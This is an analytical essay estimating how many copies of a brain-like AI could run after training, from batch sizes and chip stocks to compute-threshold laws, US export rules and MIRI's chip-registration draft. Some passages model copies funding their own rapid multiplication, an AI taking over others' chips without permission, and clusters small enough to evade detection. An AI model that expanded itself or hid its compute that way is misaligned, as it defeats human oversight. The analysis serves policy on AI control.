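Researchers have measured how far parallel learning can go in today's neural networks. In each training step, the program works out corrections from a batch of many pieces of text, averages the corrections, and changes the weights once. Different machines can process different parts of a batch, so larger batches let more machines work at the same time. Doubling a small batch halves the number of steps. Above a threshold called the critical batch size, the number of steps falls much more slowly as the batch grows, according to *How to Allocate Your Tokens* (2026).

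*Power Lines* (2025) defines the critical batch size as the smallest amount of data that could reach a given performance, divided by the smallest number of steps that could. It quotes an earlier result for a model with 302 million parameters:

critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × *D*^0.47

where *D* is the number of training tokens. For a fixed amount of data, the size of the model made little difference. This matters for Gwern's argument. He expected the useful batch to grow with the complexity of the tasks, and thought that a general AI in training could probably use as much parallel hardware as its developer had. If the amount of data is what counts, an AI that learns from little data can't use as much.

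At 10 tokens per second, twenty years is 6.3 billion tokens, for which the rule gives a critical batch of about 920,000 tokens. For the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3, it gives about 36 million. The smaller batch doesn't necessarily make training slow, because there are far fewer tokens to process. At these batch sizes, training would take about 6,800 steps on the twenty years of tokens and about 420,000 on Llama 3's data.

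A batch of 920,000 tokens is about 26 hours of one copy's experience. How many copies can share it depends on how long each has to continue without interruption before the developer can merge what they have learned. For copies that run at human speed, the results are:

| Experience before each merge | Copies learning at once | Time to get through 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 920 | 8 days |
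| 10 minutes | 150 | 7 weeks |
| 1 hour | 26 | 9 months |
| 1 day | 1 | 19 years |

Byrnes's example, with ten children and one hour, is well within these limits. But training in the couple of weeks he mentions would require about 520 copies, and each could contribute at most three minutes before the next merge unless the copies ran faster than people. The usual model of this trade-off implies that training at the critical batch size takes twice as much data as training in very small steps. If so, the twenty years would become forty and all the training times would double, but the number of copies learning at once would stay the same.

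The table applies a rule from a small language model to a kind of AI that doesn't exist, so its numbers are only illustrative. A different learning algorithm could have a much larger or smaller critical batch.

The start of training may be the hardest part to share. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size as models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters trained. It was near zero at first, rose quickly and then levelled off. The researchers trained the smaller model in 43% fewer steps, with slightly better results, by starting with small batches and enlarging them.

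If something similar is true of brain-like AI, a developer might have to raise one infant before raising many older children in parallel. Suppose one copy has to live through the first year at human speed, and 100 copies can share the other 19 years. Training then takes 1.19 years, and the formula gives only 17 copies, although the cluster can run 100. Most of the cluster's chips would be idle for the first year, unless the developer waited until the end of that year to rent them.

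Merging already works for today's neural networks. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that copies of the same model can exchange changes to their weights, which people can't do. This may not work for copies that have drifted far apart. The commenter accepts, for example, that a model trained only on proteins might be unable to share with one trained only on computer code. Byrnes's ten children might avoid that problem because they would start out identical and merge after an hour.

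### One fast copy or a hundred slow ones

If copies can't pool what they learn, the developer has to make one copy faster. A cluster that runs one copy at 100 times human speed can train it in ten weeks, and afterwards has the capacity of 100 copies running at human speed. But the developer still has only one copy, unless the same hardware can also run many slower ones.

Cannell doubts that GPUs could make a brain-sized model run that fast. Such a model needs about 1,000 GPUs to run at all, and the connections between them limit its speed. He argues that a million GPUs would run a million instances at human speed, not a thousand at 1,000 times human speed. He expects large speed-ups only from future chips that combine memory and arithmetic, as synapses do. If he is right and learning has to be serial, training on GPUs would take about twenty years, as long as raising a child. The training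 cluster could then run 1,000 copies, even though the formula gives 1.

Byrnes is more optimistic about speed, because he thinks the model will be smaller and electronic circuits switch millions of times faster than neurons. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimates that if the brain's useful contents fit into 10 GB, a gaming GPU could read all of them 100 times a second, which Byrnes thinks is very likely enough for thinking at human speed. But if a human-speed copy really needed to read everything 100 times a second, a copy 100 times as fast would need 100 times the memory speed, and the developer would have to spread it over many chips.

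One copy at 100 times human speed and 100 copies at human speed do the same amount of thinking, but the results can be very different. In a week, the fast copy can do nearly two years of human-speed thinking about a problem, while each slow copy can do only a week's worth. The fast copy is therefore better for work in which each step depends on the last, such as a long proof or learning a new science from its basics. It can also switch between 100 jobs if it has enough memory to keep track of them, whereas 100 slow copies can't combine into one fast copy.

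*The economic costs of running a single John von Neumann* considers how AIs might plan a chemical factory. One copy could learn accounting and another industrial automation, and they could then work together as specialists do. The discussion also includes the view that one AI would do better by spending longer and learning all the fields in turn, though it allows that a team might be best. Companies could buy copies already trained in common skills such as accounting, so nobody would need to repeat that training.

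The fast copy loses much of its advantage when it has to wait for people or machines. If half of a ten-hour job is waiting for a laboratory instrument, the fast copy still needs a little over five hours. A hundred slow copies can talk to 100 customers at once, but the fast copy can't finish a conversation much faster than they can, because it has to wait for the customer to reply.

The gap between the fast copy and the hundred slow ones grows after training, because brain-like copies keep learning. In the next ten weeks, the fast copy gains another twenty years of experience, while each slow copy gains ten weeks of its own. Unless the developer can merge what the slow copies learn, the fast copy could soon know a good deal that none of them had time to learn.

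### What if the first versions are far less efficient than a brain?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to Byrnes's scenario in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects people to build inefficient versions of a brain-like AI well before they can train one on a few chips. Such a version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts, but would already be better than them at some specific tasks. He expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before a larger group has built powerful AI. That estimate excludes scenarios in which other groups are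 deliberately holding back.

Greenblatt's general reason is that technologies usually work badly before they work well. Another commenter added that evolution could only improve the brain step by step, so each part must have been useful on its own, and AIs with only some of the parts should be useful too. Someone replied that engineers also developed the steam engine in stages, but if a person copied a modern one piece by piece, it might do nothing until the last piece was in place. Byrnes agrees that early versions will work worse, but claims that they won't do anything impressive that language models can't already do until the work is almost finished.

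He also questions whether the first general AI will need one of the world's biggest clusters. Researchers do far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones. If a university group found a much better algorithm, he thinks it might first try to reach human level with the computers it had, before doing the extra work to make the algorithm run on an enormous cluster. This is plausible if the algorithm is nearly as efficient as the brain. If it is 1,000 times less efficient, a small group could still find it but couldn't afford to train it fully. At Greenblatt's price of about $200,000 for one lifetime of compute, 1,000 lifetimes would cost $200 million.

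How many copies that $200 million run would leave depends on the kind of inefficiency. Greenblatt's lifetime of 3 × 10²³ FLOP implies a running cost of about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If training takes 1,000 times as much compute and lasts six months, with an overhead of 1, there are several possibilities:

| Source of the extra compute | Experience | Running cost of one copy | Copy count |
|---|---|---|---|
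| 1,000 times as much experience | 20,000 years | 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 40,000 |
| 32 times as much of each | 630 years | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 1,300 |
| 1,000 times the running cost | 20 years | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 40 |

The developer needs the same cluster in every case, equivalent to about 19,000 H100s at full speed. As with Cotra's factor of 1,000, inefficiency in data multiplies the number of copies, while inefficiency per second of thought cancels out. A learning step that took a lot of compute would also multiply the number of copies, because the developer could skip that step when running them.

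The history of neural networks suggests that early systems will need too much data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says it isn't clear that models have become much more efficient at learning from data in recent years. He thinks they have improved mainly because developers have used more and better data. If brain-like AI started out with the same weakness, its training hardware could run thousands of copies of it.

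Byrnes doesn't expect brain-like AI to have that weakness. But he thinks his estimate of the compute needed to run such an AI could be wrong, and some of the possible errors would also keep the number of copies low. Researchers might simulate the brain in far more detail than necessary, or build a complicated program of which only a small part does useful work. He compares this to the early use of attention, the step in which a transformer compares tokens with one another, alongside other components that later proved unnecessary. These mistakes would increase the compute needed for each second of thought without requiring more training experience. Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss an important principle and make up for it with more compute, which could go toward more training experience, more compute per second of thought, or both.

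Greenblatt also suggests combining brain-like learning with the methods of language models. His example is 10²⁶ FLOP of training on the best human-made data. One copy running at 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would take about 6,300 years to use that much compute, so the hardware for a six-month training run could run about 13,000 copies. A hybrid might therefore arrive earlier than a purely brain-like AI and in much larger numbers. Byrnes doubts that the combination would help, because a learner that automatically repeated what it heard would be less likely to notice when it didn't understand.

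Even if all the inefficiency is in running the AI, the number of copies may not stay low. Suppose a developer runs 40 copies on the equivalent of 19,000 H100s and then finds a way to run each copy with a thousandth of the arithmetic. The same cluster could run 40,000 copies, if it had enough memory. Greenblatt expects improvements of that size to take a while. Byrnes thinks people will make most of them before the AI looks impressive, in which case the improvements would already have reduced the size of the training cluster.

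### When is it only a handful?

Training would have to take more than two years to give the AI twenty years of experience and leave fewer than ten copies. Few companies would choose to wait that long. A nine-month run, the length at which Epoch AI expects training times to stop growing, would leave about 27 copies. Someone with very little hardware who is willing to wait years is the most likely to end up with only a few.

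Developers who rent chips have little reason to train slowly. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, the whole training run takes about 17,500 H100-hours at full speed. Renting ten chips for ten weeks costs about the same as renting 52 for two weeks, and the larger cluster can run five times as many copies. For a developer who can find the chips, the limit is likely to be how well the learning can be shared or sped up. The evidence from critical batch sizes is compatible with anything from a few dozen copies to many hundreds.

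A thousand copies would require the developer to finish training the AI in a week. Larger numbers are more likely to come from an AI that needs far more experience than a person, including experience it imagines or rehearses, or from a model so large that even the smallest cluster that can hold it has spare computing power. Training is brain-efficient only in the second case, which could still leave a thousand copies.

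## Can the builder quickly get hardware for more copies?

Besides the copies that fit on the training cluster, the builder can run more on any other suitable chips it can pay for. If a copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, renting its hardware costs about 28 cents an hour, so a copy that earned an ordinary wage could pay for a hundred copies. If it needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the rent is $28 an hour, which is nearly the whole wage. The compute needed to run a copy cancels out when calculating how many copies the training cluster can run, but it largely determines how fast the number can grow afterwards.

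### What if training uses up the budget?

In comments on Karnofsky's post, readers discussed whether a developer that rents its chips might have no money left after training. In one example, a developer spends 99% of its budget on training and can then afford only about 1% as much compute for running the AI.

The training run in Karnofsky's example uses enough compute to run 317 million copies for a year, so 1% of that compute would run about 3 million copies for a year. A brain-efficient training run uses only enough compute to run one copy for 20 years, and 1% of that would run one copy for about ten weeks.

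One reply was that a developer who raised money for a speculative project could probably raise at least as much again once it worked. As computing gets cheaper, someone will also soon be able to afford twice the compute that the first training run used. After brain-efficient training, a second budget of the same size would be enough to run only 20 copies for a year.

But brain-efficient training would be so cheap that its cost is a poor guide to how much a developer could raise afterwards. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, the training run takes 17,500 H100-hours, or about $49,000 at late-2026 rents. Investors who saw a general AI made for that price would probably offer far more than another $49,000. Running a million copies for a year would cost about $2.5 billion, 50,000 times as much as training. That is a huge sum for a new company, but 5% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expects to spend on compute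 in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per copy, training would cost $4.9 million, and running a million copies would cost about $245 billion a year.

Owning the chips makes the budget problem much smaller. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity for computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power for one H100 costs about 11 cents an hour, around 4% of the rent. An owner who runs copies gives up the rent other customers would have paid, but doesn't have to raise much new money.

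The leading developers mostly rent their hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. But a renter doesn't necessarily lose its chips when training ends, because rental contracts can last for years. A developer that signs a one-year contract and trains for two weeks has already committed to paying for the remaining 50 weeks.

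### How many chips are there outside the training cluster?

In devrandom's estimate for Llama 3, the compute overhang (the chips ready to run a new AI) was the training cluster. For a brain-like AI trained on ten chips, almost all of the overhang would be in chips outside the training cluster. Finnveden's estimate allows for this because it covers all the world's chips, and a small training run would keep very few of them from running copies.

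The builder may already own or control some of those chips. Developers run many experiments before a final training run, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for such experiments. A group that trained its AI on ten H100s might have used many more while testing versions that failed. If it had 32 H100s in all, it could run 320 copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, but only three at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each.

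A large company would start with far more hardware. Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that about half of its compute that year went to research and development. That half could run 8.7 million copies if each needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 87,000 if each needed 10¹⁶. OpenAI would have to interrupt its other research, but it wouldn't need to rent more chips or take any from its customers.

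Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It converts different kinds of chip to H100-equivalents by comparing how many eight-bit operations each can do per second. If installing a chip takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating by then.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI's Li estimates that the total computing power of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in a year. According to a Russian news report on the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), that year ran from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's earlier figures imply that companies had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, so 2.6-fold growth would bring the total to about 31 million by mid-2026.

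AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives a performance rating for the H100 that works out to about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with eight-bit ones. At the lower speed, 31 million H100s could run:

- 310 million copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each
- 3.1 million copies at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each

The first figure supports Byrnes's expectation in *Foom & Doom 1* that there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs at human speed. It is also close to Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million, because the cluster he would need to finish his training run in a year happens to be about as powerful as all the AI chips sold by mid-2026.

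These totals are upper limits for chips running at their full 16-bit speed. At the average speed of Meta's H100s while training Llama 3 70B, they would fall to about 84 million and 840,000. Eight-bit arithmetic would double them if the AI worked well with it. Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers, so its total leaves out gaming cards, which Byrnes thinks could each run a copy. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired.

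Memory could change the count in either direction. Li's larger figure of 4.6 is for agents with long contexts, whose speed depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. According to the Russian report, Epoch AI calculates that one of NVIDIA's newest GPUs, the GB300, can run such agents eight times as fast as an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. But in a test with the language model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated speed. If brain-like copies need a lot of memory, converting the world's chips to H100s by arithmetic speed alone may still understate how many copies the newer chips can run.

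Few of these chips are idle. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says that demand still exceeds supply. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five leading AI developers probably used less than half of the world's total. A builder that isn't one of the five owners would have to persuade them to rent it chips that other customers also want.

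### What does it cost to rent hardware for one copy?

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $2.82 an hour as the market rent for an H100, based on prices from many cloud companies. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a similar price for rentals completed in mid-October, although the median advertised price was $3.53. The table uses a rent of $2.80 an hour and assumed earnings of $30 an hour per copy.

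| Running cost of one copy | Rent per hour | Copies that one wage can pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 2.8 cents | 1,070 |
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 28 cents | 107 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | $2.80 | 10.7 |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | $28 | 1.07 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | $280 | 0.11 |

At the low end of Carlsmith's range for the compute needed to match a brain, a copy would earn enough to rent hardware for a thousand others, but at the high end it would earn less than a ninth of its own rent. The amount of compute matters because customers pay for a copy's work, whatever hardware it runs on, while the cloud company charges for the chips.

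The table assumes the hardware runs at full speed. At the speed Meta achieved in training, the rent would be $1.04 an hour for a copy that needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and $104 an hour for one that needs 10¹⁶, so running the larger copy would lose money on any job that paid less than $104 an hour.

A copy that needs little arithmetic could still be expensive if it needs a lot of memory. Suppose each copy learns on the job and needs its own 100 GB of weights. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so each copy takes up one and a quarter H100s and costs $3.50 an hour, even if its arithmetic would cost only 28 cents. One wage then pays for between eight and nine copies. If Cannell is right that a brain-sized model needs about 1,000 GPUs, the hardware costs $2,800 an hour. That would be $2.80 per copy if a thousand copies shared the weights and all had work, but a single copy with its own weights would cost more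 than any ordinary wage.

### Can the copies pay for their own growth?

Suppose the builder starts with 100 copies and finds each of them remote work at $30 an hour. They work around the clock, customers pay once a week, and the builder spends everything on rented H100s for the following week. The builder has already paid for the first week's hardware. The number of copies then grows as follows:

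Copies next week = copies this week × hourly wage ÷ hourly rent per copy

In the first week, the 100 copies earn $504,000. Renting one H100 for a week costs about $470, so this is enough to rent about 1,070 H100s for a week. These can run about 10,700 copies if each needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but only about 107 if each needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

| | Copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | H100s needed | Copies at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | H100s needed |
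|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| After 1 week | 10,700 | 1,070 | 107 | 1,070 |
| After 2 weeks | 1.1 million | 115,000 | 115 | 1,150 |
| After 3 weeks | 123 million | 12.3 million | 123 | 1,230 |

The last row for the cheaper copies is only hypothetical. They would need about 40% of all the AI chips sold by mid-2026, and nobody could rent that many in a week at $2.80 an hour. The first step is realistic in size, though. It requires 1,070 H100-equivalents, and chip companies had sold almost 30,000 times that many.

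If each copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the number of copies doubles about every ten weeks if nothing goes wrong. The copies would have to spend at least 93% of their time on paid work to cover the rent on their hardware. They would lose money if an H100 cost more than $3 an hour, which is below the median advertised price. To expand quickly, the builder would need outside investment or better-paid work. If each copy earned $100 an hour, it could pay the rent for 3.6 copies, and 100 copies would become about 4,600 in three weeks.

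Early versions of brain-like AI might well need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per copy. Greenblatt expects them to already be better than top experts at some specific tasks. If so, they might still earn enough to pay for more hardware, as long as those tasks were well paid and there were enough of them.

### What would slow the growth?

Finding work and getting paid would probably take longer than the example allows. Customers need time to trust a new kind of worker, and they often pay weeks after receiving a bill. If each round of work and payment took a month, the three steps in the table would take three months. Each new copy also needs a job. Working around the clock, 1.1 million copies supply as many hours as about 4.8 million full-time employees. At 123 million copies, the equivalent is more than 500 million employees, nearly four times the full-time workforce of the United States.

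Employers wouldn't hire that many at $30 an hour, so wages for the work that copies can do would fall. Copies that need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could cover their hardware rent until the wage dropped below 28 cents an hour. If each copy needed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a 7% fall in the wage would stop the growth.

Cloud companies may have no chips to rent. SemiAnalysis lists H100s available without a long contract as sold out from February to April 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, which SemiAnalysis published during that shortage, attributes the rush for GPUs to demand for Anthropic's models, demand for open models and demand from newly funded companies. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that Anthropic tightened its usage limits at busy times and that Google's chief executive called Google "supply constrained".

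Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to turn sudden success into hardware. According to Epoch AI, its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But its compute spending was reportedly due only to double in the next quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. Anthropic was already using more than a million H100-equivalents, though, and a builder with ten chips could grow much faster before reaching the same limits.

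New production can't fill the gap quickly. The estimates of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 31 million by mid-2026 imply sales of about 420,000 a week, so the third step in the growth example would take about seven months of the world's production. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. That is fast for an industry but much slower than copies that multiply a hundredfold in a week. A newcomer would also have trouble ordering its own chips. Epoch AI found that four chip designers used more than 90% of the world's 2025 supply of two essential inputs, the high-speed memory that AI chips use and the advanced packaging that connects this memory to the processor.

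Advance payments also slow the builder down. SemiAnalysis's prices for contracts of three months or more assume that the customer pays 25% at the start, which is about $1,530 for one H100 over three months. The first week's earnings of $504,000 could cover that payment for about 330 H100s, enough for 3,300 copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each rather than 10,700. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the advance payment for one new copy would be about $15,300. A copy that earned $30 an hour and paid $28 an hour in rent would take 45 weeks to save that much.

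Hardware rents would rise as the copies multiplied, and they have already been rising. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that found rents had risen 35% for H100s and 160% for H200s since January. SemiAnalysis's main index has hardly changed over the same period, possibly because it gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies. But SemiAnalysis's contract price figures rose from $1.50–$2.05 an hour in January to $2.10–$2.70 in April. Epoch AI thinks a wider shortage is probably near, especially for agents with long contexts.

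A 35% rise from $2.80 would put an H100 at $3.78 an hour. At a wage of $30 an hour, a copy that needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would then lose almost $8 an hour, while the rent for a copy that needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would rise from 28 to 38 cents. Builders whose copies need only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could outbid most other customers, because ten of those copies on one H100 earn $300 an hour. If wages stayed at $30, competition between builders could push the rent for an H100 up towards $300 an hour. Most of the earnings would then go to the owners of the chips, and the number of copies would depend on how many chips other customers gave up.

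Customer checks are probably the weakest obstacle, at least for small orders. The cloud company Akamai requires a valid credit card and asks customers to request access to its more powerful GPUs, according to its *Preisgestaltung für Cloud GPU*. Its staff can review a new customer's account before helping to set it up. Someone with a real company and a working card might get through such checks in a few days. A cloud company would have more reason to look closely at an order for 100,000 GPUs, if only to make sure it gets paid.

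### Where would a million fast copies run?

The million John von Neumanns that Byrnes imagines would think very fast and have larger minds than the original. Ask them about a subject they hadn't met in training, he writes, and they could spend a day studying it, which for them would be months or years. The number of H100s they would need depends on how fast each copy runs and how much compute it needs at human speed:

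| Speed of one million copies | At 10¹² FLOP/s | At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 100 times human speed | 100,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |

A copy running at 100 times human speed would do a little over three months of human thinking in a day, which is near the slow end of the range Byrnes describes. Larger minds would need more hardware than the table shows.

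A builder who trained the AI on ten H100s would have only a tiny fraction of this. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, the builder would need 10,000 times as many chips to run a million copies at human speed, and a million times as many for the fast ones. At Byrnes's much lower guess of 10¹² FLOP/s, ten H100s could run 10,000 human-speed copies, so a million would require another 990, which would cost about $2,800 an hour.

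If a large AI company trained the first brain-like AI, it could probably run a million human-speed copies on its own hardware. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, they would use less than an eighth of the computing power that OpenAI was using for research and development. A small group would have to rent the 100,000 H100s needed, for about $280,000 an hour. Rentals this large do happen. Epoch AI describes a 2026 deal in which Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, but Anthropic was already one of the world's largest users of AI chips by then.

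Hardware for the fast copies is much harder to get. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, they would need ten million H100s, about a third of all those sold by mid-2026. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the five leading developers together were using about 6 million at the end of 2025. No company could assemble ten million from its own research chips, and it would need most of the industry to give up its hardware.

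Byrnes says a powerful AI could gain resources through unexploited opportunities, including chips whose rent hasn't yet risen. An AI might also take over other people's chips without permission and use them to get more. Either way, it would draw on the same world stock of chips.

Byrnes expects that brain-like AI could go from unimpressive to superintelligent before its developers finish testing it or offer it to customers. He also argues that developers will feel little pressure to earn money early because the research needs so little compute. Developers in that position would have no earnings from the AI and no reason to have reserved 100,000 GPUs, so they would find the hardware harder to arrange.

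A superintelligent AI might earn or raise money much faster than the copies in the growth example, which do ordinary work at ordinary wages. But unless each copy needs far less than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a small group that had just finished a ten-chip training run would probably have only hundreds or thousands of copies in the first weeks, and would need someone with a large data centre to agree to run a million.

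## What does a small number of copies change for governments trying to control AI?

A small group with a brain-like AI would need other people's data centres to run a million copies, which gives governments a possible point of control. Existing AI laws make little use of it. Most of them cover models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and brain-efficient training would fall well below those thresholds. Rules about the hardware that runs copies could slow the spread of such an AI. But if each copy needs little computing power, a builder could still run a hundred or more without any inspector knowing.

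### What the present laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027. Most duties in both state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

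Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 3% of the EU threshold and 0.3% of the American ones.

| Training run | Training compute | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California and New York (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²² FLOP | Below | Below |
| One lifetime, Greenblatt's estimate | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Below | Below |
| 20 years at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Above | Below |
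| 1,000 lifetimes | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Above | Above |

If an AI trains on twenty years of experience, its training run crosses the EU threshold only if each copy needs more than 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The last row shows the inefficient early version that Greenblatt expects. That version would exceed the compute thresholds, but the later, efficient version would not.

European law has other ways to regulate a small model. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users, whatever its training compute. Its guidelines also treat a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training used more than about 10²³ FLOP, which brings lighter duties such as documentation. But Ord points out that the EU requires oversight only when a company deploys the model. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to become superintelligent before its developers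 offer it to anyone, and in that case the oversight would come too late.

Ord also worries that a developer can train a model with less compute than the legal threshold and then make it much more capable by using more compute on each task. Legislators could count the compute used to run a model as well, but that depends on how someone uses it. The law would then regulate use, whereas the thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models. A limit on the number of copies would have the same problem.

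### Why control could move to the hardware that runs copies

A developer that has just trained a language model already has enough chips to run tens of thousands of copies or more, so a government that wants to prevent a large population has to act before training ends. But someone who trains a brain-like AI on ten H100s would have to buy or rent far more chips to run a million copies, and a seller or an official could notice any of those purchases or rentals.

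Large clusters are also easier to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They suggest locating the world's AI chips by combining sales records, satellite images, power consumption and tips from whistleblowers. The table shows how hard they think it would be to find clusters of different sizes, and how many copies each could run.

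| H100-equivalents in one place | How hard to find | Copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Copies at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 10,000 | 100 |
| Under 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | Under 1,000 | Under 10 |

Anyone with more than a few hundred copies would have trouble hiding the hardware if each copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but might be able to hide thousands if each needs only 10¹⁴. Hardware controls would therefore work best on copies that are expensive to run. Those copies would spread slowly even without controls, because their work barely brings in enough to cover the rent on their hardware.

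### What American rules reach in late 2026

The closest thing to a limit on hardware for running AI is a US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Katten's summary, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), chip suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a company from China or another restricted country with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H100s, enough for 7,500 copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each or 75 at 10¹⁶.

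The rule counts the capacity of the chips, so it applies whether the customer is training a model or running one. It also adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which makes it harder to evade by spreading copies over several sites. Suppliers have to ask who a data centre's customers are, and if the data centre refuses to answer, the government presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use. Checks like these could reveal a builder who was quickly renting more chips. But the limit covers only companies from the listed countries, so a start-up in California could rent 100,000 H100s without triggering it.

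Its legal basis is also open to challenge. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing capacity wasn't an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate still hadn't passed it in mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

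An earlier proposal, made by the Commerce Department in 2024, would have gone further in checking customers. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any who might be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, according to EIN Presswire's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024). The reporting duty concerned training, so a foreign customer who rented chips only to run copies of a finished model could have avoided a report.

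A register of chips is further off. The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling, would require some way of checking where exported AI chips are. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose location signals, periodic inspections or another method. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a periodic inspection. The bill doesn't require a way to switch chips off remotely, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

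The semiconductor industry's trade group has called chip tracking "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the chip-tracking bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In mid-November, legislators were still deciding whether to include the bill in the annual defence act. It would cover only exported chips, not the large number that stay in the United States.

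### How many copies fit under MIRI's limit?

The MIRI draft would apply to everyone. Owners would have to register any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility and accept monitoring of what it does. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. The number of copies that fit under the limit follows from the definition:

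1. The draft counts an H100 as 989 trillion FLOP/s, so 16 of them can do 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
2. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, an unregistered cluster can run 158 copies.
3. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per copy, it can run one.

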